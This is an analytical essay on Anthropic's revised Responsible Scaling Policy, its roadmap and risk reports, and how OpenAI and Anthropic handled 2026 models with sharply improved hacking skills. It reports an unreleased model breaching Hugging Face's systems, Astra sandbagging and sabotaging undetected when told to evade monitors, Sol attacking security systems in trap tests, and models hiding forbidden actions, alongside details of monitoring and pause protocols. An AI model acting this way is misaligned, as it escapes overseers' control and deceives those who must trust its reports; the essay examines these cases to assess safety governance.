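Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Whether these promises apply depends on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
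| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay as needed until its own are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Several companies are close together, and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

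The last situation prompted the rewrite. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises do not cover. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar dangers, it must publish a comparison with them and get approval for the risk report from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the board consults.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times by July 8, 2026. It still listed the last revision, version 3.4, as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

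Some revisions tightened the policy. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report. But version 3.4 also loosened a requirement to share the complete report with all staff with regular clearance, so that it must now reach at least 200 people inside the company. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

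It is harder to tell whether other changes made the policy stricter or looser. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make one. Since version 3.3, it must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which seems harder. But the threshold now also covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, when before it covered only far more damaging ones.

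The threshold for automated AI research needed the most rewriting. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified that it meant doubling progress itself. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a ninefold improvement overall. Compressing two such years into one would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

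Anthropic also decided in version 3.4 that AI would not cross the threshold by only offsetting a slowdown in progress from other sources, because the company wants to detect progress that speeds itself up. For example, if progress from other sources slowed to threefold a year and AI tools brought it back up to ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but the overall rate would be no faster than before. The decision is defensible, though it means that AI could supply half the company's pace of progress without triggering the policy.

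Anthropic changed the definition a week before July 15, the cutoff date for its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic did eventually reach the unwelcome conclusion that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. It disclosed this on November 10 in a document for investors. In a technical report dated the day before, the company had concluded, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the technical report is about a single model and the disclosure is about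 where the company's research is heading.

The announcement came before some of the planned safeguards were due. Anthropic's list for this threshold includes central records of all its critical AI development, which it aimed to have by January 1, 2027. Unlike the original policy's requirements, a roadmap date doesn't depend on what a model can do.

### Which roadmap goals did Anthropic meet?

Anthropic completed two goals by early April 2026. For the first, it chose and started two ambitious security projects. For the second, it wrote an internal report on how changing how it keeps data could improve its safeguards. The table shows what happened to the seven goals on its May roadmap.

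| Goal | Target date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Met, in Anthropic's judgment |
| Finish the first phase of the two security projects | September 30, 2026, moved from May 15 | Broadly met |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Completed on October 6 |
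| Automate investigations of misuse | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of AI development and have AI search them for problems | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

The clearest success was the automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared it with outside testers who had competed for rewards by attacking the company's biological weapons filters. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the competitions had taken weeks or months. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic's archive of past goals, shows that the company was only moderately confident of success when it set the goal, so the goal was not obviously easy. But Anthropic designed both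 the system and the comparison, and it had not yet published a detailed account.

The security projects show the advantage of being able to change plans. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good. These improvements resemble the broad, dull work that Karnofsky thought the old policy had crowded out. In May, the company also doubted that isolated computer networks would be practical within a year or two. By October, after building prototypes, it planned to run some models on isolated systems in the near future. The prototypes mostly tested how much isolation would slow people down and did not include matching physical security.

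The goal on Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, is a less reassuring case. Anthropic kept the document public and measured its models against it. It also planned to check its training data regularly, but stopped after an initial check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It tested its alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals were most effective.

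Dropping a check that finds nothing new can be a sensible way to avoid safety clutter. But such a check is also meant to catch rare problems, and one or two clean samples are weak evidence that none will occur. The October roadmap contains no new alignment goal with a target date, although Anthropic still promises to keep the public Constitution current.

Anthropic's record is therefore fairly good by its own assessment. It was open about the postponement and the unfinished parts, but it also chose the goals, decided what counted as meeting them and could remove them.

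### What the risk reports revealed

A risk report sets out the dangers Anthropic has considered, the protections it uses and the risk it thinks remains. Unlike the reports that accompany each model release, it can also cover models used only inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misaligned AI on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong and includes Claude's review of it.

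In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, saw a more serious problem in the company's disclosure that its filters against biological weapons had not covered one of its own systems for eleven months.

From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people used the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but many vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. The filters did not run on any of the users' roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer would have received an alert.

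Anthropic later had one of its models search everything these people had written, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety tests, and 62 came from neither. The search suggests that little misuse occurred, although it could have missed some.

The gap opened the month Anthropic first put these protections into use and lasted through nine months of the older, stricter policy. Staff had built the filters because of a binding promise, but that promise did not ensure that the filters ran everywhere. Anthropic closed the gap four months before it published the report, so the report may have played no part in finding it. But Version 3.0 required the company to report noteworthy departures from its stated protections, and outsiders could not have discovered this one themselves.

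Outside reviewers have also started checking the reports, before the policy required outside review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

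METR had much more access for a second project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It was also allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers could learn METR's conclusions but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. That is still better than relying on Anthropic alone, since METR publicly disagreed with the company about the warning threshold.

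### The argument for goals a company can reach

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, favors goals that are ambitious, achievable and useful under many different assumptions about how AI develops. His case and the reasons Anthropic gave depend on several premises.

One argument for near-term goals is that people work harder toward a goal they think they can reach. Anthropic's history supports this, because staff across the company helped build its jailbreak defenses, while the near-impossible security standard at the next level created little urgency. But a company allowed to choose achievable goals can choose easy ones. Anthropic responds by publishing its goals beside the industry recommendations, so readers can see how far the goals fall short, and by saying it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot meet it.

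A harder objection is that Anthropic could not have released a model that needed jailbreak defenses without them, whereas missing a roadmap goal carries no such penalty. The success of the defenses therefore does not show that roadmap goals will work as well. The automated jailbreak system is encouraging, but researchers might have wanted to build it anyway. The central records of AI development will be a better test because they require many teams to change how they work.

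Another premise is that nobody can specify the right safeguards far in advance. Anthropic found that its laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. It therefore makes sense to do work that is useful whatever such studies show. Central records, for instance, could expose a thief, a malicious employee or an AI model tampering with its successor's training.

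Flexibility also makes it easier for people to reach the conclusion they want. Version 3.0 replaced lists of required safeguards for future models with a "strong argument" that the risk is under control, and in most cases Anthropic judges its own argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. But Karnofsky felt the most pressure to judge favorably when an unfavorable finding could have forced a pause. Removing the threat of a pause relieves that pressure, but the finding may then have little effect. Anthropic probably found it easier to announce in November that it had met its research threshold because the announcement did not oblige it to stop.

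The third premise is that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. But every leading developer can use this reasoning, and rivals may copy the looser commitments without the roadmap or the reports. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, share this concern. Companies have followed Anthropic's lead before, when they wrote their first frameworks. Anthropic's main protection against this risk is its promise to match competitors that have strong safeguards. That promise could reward rivals for being careful, but it does not address rivals with weak safeguards.

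Karnofsky argues that Anthropic gave up less than it seems. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he expected people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments", but he points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

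Karnofsky is right about what the old policy allowed, but his reply also gives people less reason to rely on the new one, since Anthropic can revise it just as easily. The company also dropped the pause commitment preemptively, before a rival's carelessness had tested it, so people who relied on the old promise had some reason to expect it to last longer.

Williams and Freund give the new version qualified approval. They value the roadmap and risk reports for making Anthropic more transparent, although both still depend largely on what the company chooses to report. They also think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow in practice. In their view, whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

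### Fixing the procedure and leaving the details open

A company can fix the procedure for changing its rules and leave the rules themselves open to revision. This is a middle option between a promise it can never change and one it can change at will.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, studied this idea in American environmental, health and safety regulation. They defined "planned adaptation" as revising rules as knowledge improves and also taking steps to produce that knowledge. They found few examples, including the national limits on air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency must review these limits every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, and research on how pollution affects health continues between reviews.

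To Etzioni's mixed scanning, planned adaptation adds a fixed date for reconsidering a rule and a plan for having better evidence by then.

Anthropic's current policy includes parts of this approach. The company publishes reports on a schedule, and some roadmap goals, such as the comparison of jailbreak methods, produce evidence that can improve later rules. The policy's weakest part is that Anthropic proposes and approves changes to its own rules and only has to consult the Trust, whereas a public agency revises the air pollution limits that bind power stations and carmakers. Anthropic can also publish a change on the day it takes effect.

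A stronger procedure would prevent a late change from determining the result of a test already under way. If a company changes a threshold within, say, 60 days of a risk report's cutoff date, it could report its conclusion under both the old and new definitions. For the August report, Anthropic would have had to use both the new definition and the one it replaced on July 8. This rule would not delay improvements, and nobody would have to decide whether a change was stricter or looser, which can be difficult, as the revised weapons threshold shows.

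### What the law now requires

Governments have started to require parts of this procedure. California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all call for companies to write a safety framework and keep it up to date.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Legal duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
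| Review of the framework | At least once a year | Much as in California | At least once a year |
| When the company changes it | Publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Much as in California | Record how and why it changed, and send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

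Signing the European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting their legal duties. California's requirement to give reasons for changes would cover the kind of late change that critics have questioned, although a company can publish its reasons up to a month after the change. In Europe, the regulator receives the full framework, while the public may see only a summary.

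Relative to revenue, the maximum European fine is at least 15 times as large as California's maximum for one violation. California's framework requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so its largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's yearly revenue.

California law binds a company to its framework but lets the company decide much of the content, so it may discourage ambitious promises. Some companies deal with this by keeping separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in documents including a Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of its most important measures. OpenAI published its own compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026.

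Separate documents let a company set a difficult goal without breaking the law if it falls short. They also make it harder for outsiders to know which promises a regulator could enforce. If a goal appears only in a voluntary roadmap, as the goal about Claude's Constitution may have, the company can probably drop it without justifying the change to any government.

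## Which approach coped better when AI capabilities jumped?

California law and the European Union's code both call for companies to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Whether a year is too long depends on how much AI models improve in that time, and on how quickly a company can respond when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced that situation in 2026, with models that had become much better at hacking.

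### How much can models improve between reviews?

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by estimating how long skilled people need for each task, and most of the tasks are in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled around every seven months in METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. By then, the best public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

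If the horizon doubles every D months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/D)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months and six months between reviews, this is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2.

| Time between reviews | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
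| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

At the older rate, a company that reviewed its safeguards once a year would have faced a 3.3-fold increase between reviews. At the newer rate, it would have to review them about every six months to keep the increase between reviews from exceeding that. In October 2024, Anthropic had instead lengthened its testing interval from three months to six.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of 10% in either direction would put a year's growth between about 8 and 13 times. METR may have had more skilled people attempt its harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

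Companies can update their risk analysis when capabilities jump, without waiting for a scheduled review. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. This rule applies at release, by which time the company's staff may have been using the model for weeks.

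### Why task length is only a rough guide to danger

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete does not make it ten times as dangerous, partly because the same multiple can represent different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

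The measurements are also weakest for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler calculated that if these times were consistently too long or too short by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 27 hours could then really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

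Success on these tasks may not carry over to work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not make these extrapolations, but the gaps are a reason not to treat benchmark growth as growth in what models do at work.

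Danger can also grow faster than the chart suggests, because a particular ability can improve much faster than the average. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, its models solved 27% of a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and 76% in November. A model can also do harm without being able to complete long tasks if one short task, such as writing a working attack on widely used software, is enough. The doubling time can help a company decide how often to look for new dangers, but the company still has to test for each one.

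### How OpenAI responded to Astra

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before it had a model that could do serious damage through hacking. A model reaches Critical, the framework's highest level for cyberattacks, if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

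In August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached this level. During a test earlier that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two events overlapped, which makes it harder to tell what the framework achieved.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Soon after the breach | Stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored this work piece by piece |
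| August 6 | Concluded, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra |
| August 7 | Announced this, paused Astra work that lacked stronger security controls, and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, said its largest planned training run was still on hold, and announced that it would revise the framework |
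| August 28 | Restarted the large training run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, 25 days before it had enough evidence to place Astra at Critical. Because it acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it had those extra days to strengthen its controls. Anthropic had taken the same precaution in May 2025, when it turned on stronger safeguards without proof that its model needed them.

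OpenAI also used those weeks to improve its tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows little about how much further the ability extends, and OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. When experts tested Astra against a well-protected web browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

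### Which steps did the threshold prompt?

OpenAI has given both the breach and Astra's test results as reasons for its August measures. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company stressed it was not simply reacting to the breach. But the dates and OpenAI's later statements make it possible to separate some of the causes.

The two-week training pause is the clearest example. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it as the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety concerns. The article also notes that the framework committed the company to a pause at the Critical level, but that threshold does not seem to have caused this one. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on August 18. If it lasted a full two weeks and was over by then, it began no later than August 4, before the company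 reached its conclusion about Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the pause as a response to the breach.

The table gives the most likely reading of OpenAI's statements.

| Measure | Main cause | What OpenAI had before |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing Astra work that lacked stronger security | Threshold | A commitment to act, but not all the necessary controls |
| Monitoring all of Astra's work with tools | Threshold | Monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest |
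| Pausing some training for two weeks | Breach | No earlier pause of this kind |
| Separating research work more strictly from the internet | Breach, with the strictest rules for Astra because of the threshold | Weaker separation |
| Holding the largest training run until August 28 | Both | No earlier pause of this kind |

The threshold therefore had a real effect, but a narrower one than the headlines suggested. It gave OpenAI an agreed reason to stop work on a valuable model before anyone had used it to cause harm. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown in Astra's development as required by the framework. A significant number of research jobs were still on hold 11 days later.

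The commitment was also less strict than a promise to stop everything. OpenAI had to halt development only until it specified adequate safeguards, which is easier than getting them to work everywhere. It could then continue any Astra work that met the new controls.

### Which safeguards were ready?

OpenAI was better prepared for releasing a dangerous model than for developing one. In February 2026 it treated a model as High for cyberattacks, the level below Critical, for the first time, and it strengthened its protections with each release after that. By August it was training its models to refuse harmful requests, filtering users' requests and the models' answers, and looking for misuse afterwards. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it had also added detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for signs of a cyberattack.

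Preparing Astra for release mostly meant improving these layers. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for Sol. Other layers might stop some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers. The company could build on six months of practice, which shows the benefit of small steps.

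Protections inside the company had more serious gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. The new system works in four stages:

1. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, a small piece of text.
2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events.
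3. If it looks as though the model has broken a critical security rule, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

The company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the system first detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. That is a fast response to a person slowly copying files, but a model could carry out many attacks on its own in that time.

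OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run a model) for the work it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine", but the 20% applies only to monitored work. If that work uses 40 of every 100 units of a company's computing power, monitoring adds about eight units. Even so, few companies would accept that much extra computing without a strong reason.

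OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin quotes, said the company had not monitored the model involved in the breach because it underestimated what the model could do. Choosing safeguards by estimated ability generally has this weakness, because a model that improves more than expected will lack the safeguards it needs. Applying safeguards to every model above a fairly low level of ability wastes some effort on harmless work, but it depends less on a correct forecast. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol.

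OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had the protection but had not extended it to its own research. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had a similar gap, which lasted eleven months.

### A safeguard that weakened as the model improved

Astra's abilities also made one existing safeguard less reliable. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer or act, and OpenAI's monitors check this text for signs of bad behavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught.

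Those tests show what Astra can do when someone asks it to hide. Its ordinary behavior seems better than Sol's. OpenAI built traps to test whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. With safeguards removed, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

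When a new model behaves better but is harder to monitor, the company is less likely to need its monitors, but they will prevent less damage if the behavior tests are wrong. A company cannot assume that a safeguard that worked on one model will work on the next, because the abilities that make the new model more dangerous may also help it evade the safeguard. Detectors that inspect internal activity may be harder to fool, since they do not depend only on what the model writes.

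### What became of OpenAI's new framework?

OpenAI does not appear to have published its revised framework by early December 2026, more than three months after announcing it, but the company kept adding controls. Its *Safety* news page lists a November 9 announcement of Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

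According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For other research work, the company can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But if staff still take up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is real before giving that order, faster switches will save little time, so the automatic stop is probably the more important change.

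In this period OpenAI changed its practice first and left the written framework for later, as incremental approaches usually do. This order was reasonable after a breach, because working controls, unlike a new document, protect people. The drawback is that outsiders cannot easily tell which of the new controls OpenAI has committed to keep. On November 5, the company announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed for cybersecurity work, apparently without a revised framework in place.

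### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar jump several months earlier. Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff saw signs that it would be unusually capable. For the first time, they set aside 24 hours to check a model's behavior before deploying it on the company's own systems. The model passed, and on February 24, 2026, the day version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, Anthropic made an early version of the model available to its staff.

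In testing, Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and build attacks on them by itself. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similarly powerful tool.

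Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision to restrict the model's release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its summary of risks under the policy covers known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risks it did assess remained low, so it could have released the model to everyone if it had relied on that assessment alone.

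The policy's definition of a catastrophe may explain the gap. It covers threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems, while Anthropic's separate compliance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A large cyberattack could easily meet the framework's threshold without coming near the policy's.

Readers disagreed about whether this was a failure. In *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, an online discussion, one participant objected to the view that the policy had failed to control the release, arguing that Anthropic had restricted the model over a specific danger that the policy was not meant to address. That may be a fair account of the policy's purpose, but the gap still matters for a company trying to prevent harm. The written plan did not cover the most serious hazard of the company's next model, so somebody had to notice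 the hazard and act without the plan.

Restricting outside access to Mythos Preview protected the public better than it protected Anthropic, because such a limit does not stop a model from tampering with its developer's systems. In a separate assessment of misalignment risk, Anthropic says its staff used the model heavily for writing code, generating data and other autonomous work. Anthropic reported rare cases in which its models took actions they clearly should not have taken, and rarer ones in which they seemed to hide it. It also found mistakes late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust its monitoring too much.

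The review also helps explain why Anthropic later rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Taken literally, the old wording applied to any model that gave experts "significant help", and Anthropic acknowledged that many models already did this by making people generally more productive. The new wording is clearer, but Anthropic wrote it after it had models that arguably met the old threshold.

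### Comparing the two responses

| | OpenAI and Astra | Anthropic and Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A few days of tests raised the alarm, and more tests confirmed it 25 days later | Early signs in training, then tests that revealed the hacking abilities |
| Authority to stop | A written threshold, together with leaders' judgment | Leaders' judgment, with no cyber requirement in the policy |
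| Readiness of safeguards | Good for public release, with serious gaps in research | A new one-day check before internal use, and limited access in place of safeguards for general release |
| Delay | 27 days from the alarm to broad release | Six weeks from internal use to a limited release, with no general release of the model |
| Later revision | New controls within weeks, but apparently no revised framework by early December | A clearer weapons threshold, and a promise to use the findings in later releases |

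The two models may have differed less than the two companies' policies did. Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview resembles the first half of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The companies used different tests, so it is uncertain whether Mythos Preview would have met that threshold. Critical is the most serious level in OpenAI's policy, and Anthropic's policy had no corresponding threshold.

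A threshold made OpenAI's decision easier to explain and to check. The public could read the definition, see that the company thought its model might meet it, and compare the company's actions with its promises. People could approve of Anthropic's choice, but they had no such standard for judging it and could not predict whether the company would make the same choice next time, or with a competitor about to release a similar model.

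OpenAI wrote the threshold early but still wasn't ready. When the alarm over Astra came, about 32 months after the first framework, the company had to build much of its research security in a few weeks. A written threshold leads to preparation only if someone also has to build and test the safeguards for it by a set date. OpenAI's release protections were in better shape because new models had repeatedly given its staff reason to work on them.

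Anthropic's response shows the value of leaders who can act outside the plan. Its leaders noticed a hazard that was not listed in the policy and accepted a delay even though the policy did not require one. The company made one large decision to hold back a model, partly because it did not yet have the safeguards for a general release. It did not reach that decision by learning from a series of small fixes, so the case should not count as a success for the incremental approach in general.

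Neither company could rely on its existing tests. Astra reached the top of a public hacking test, and Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that those tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic had to give more weight to general trends and staff reports, which it considered less dependable. A comprehensive plan with tests chosen years ahead is likely to have this problem after every large jump. Companies need people who can write harder tests in a few days, a skill they can keep only through practice.

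The delays look short relative to the pace of progress. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 19% in 27 days and about 30% in six weeks. A company can wait for the alarm before building a safeguard if the work takes only that long and the company keeps the model contained in the meantime. Karnofsky doubted that even two years would be enough to build protection against state-backed hackers without a pause, and in two years the horizon would grow about a hundredfold. A company that waited for an alarm before starting that work would be exposed for a long time.

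### How much can these cases prove?

Two cases are too few to establish which approach is better. They are also not a random sample, because both became public when the companies chose to announce them. A company that never noticed a dangerous jump, or noticed and did nothing, would probably not have published an account of it.

Nearly all the details come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI itself decided both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July, the month before the alarm, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its framework. OpenAI says the team still exists.

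The two releases also differed in scope and timing. OpenAI wanted to release Astra widely and had built up its cyber safeguards over several launches, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Astra came out five months later, when defenders had had more time to fix flaws with the help of AI. A broad release in September may therefore have been less risky than one in April, regardless of the quality of the safeguards.

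It is hard to know what each company would have done without its policy. The breach alone led OpenAI to pause training and rebuild its research security, so OpenAI might have slowed Astra even without a threshold written in 2023. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a cyber threshold, so having one might only have confirmed its leaders' decision. A threshold would matter most at a company whose leaders wanted to go ahead, and neither case tested that situation.

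A sudden leap in hacking ability is also easier to recognize than a gradual change. OpenAI could name the evening on which it concluded that Astra might be too dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is harder to assess, because progress can accelerate over many months without any single model standing out. Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, but nobody has been able to give a date for the change. Days before the announcement, the company had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings inside Anthropic that the company had already crossed it. METR had warned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.
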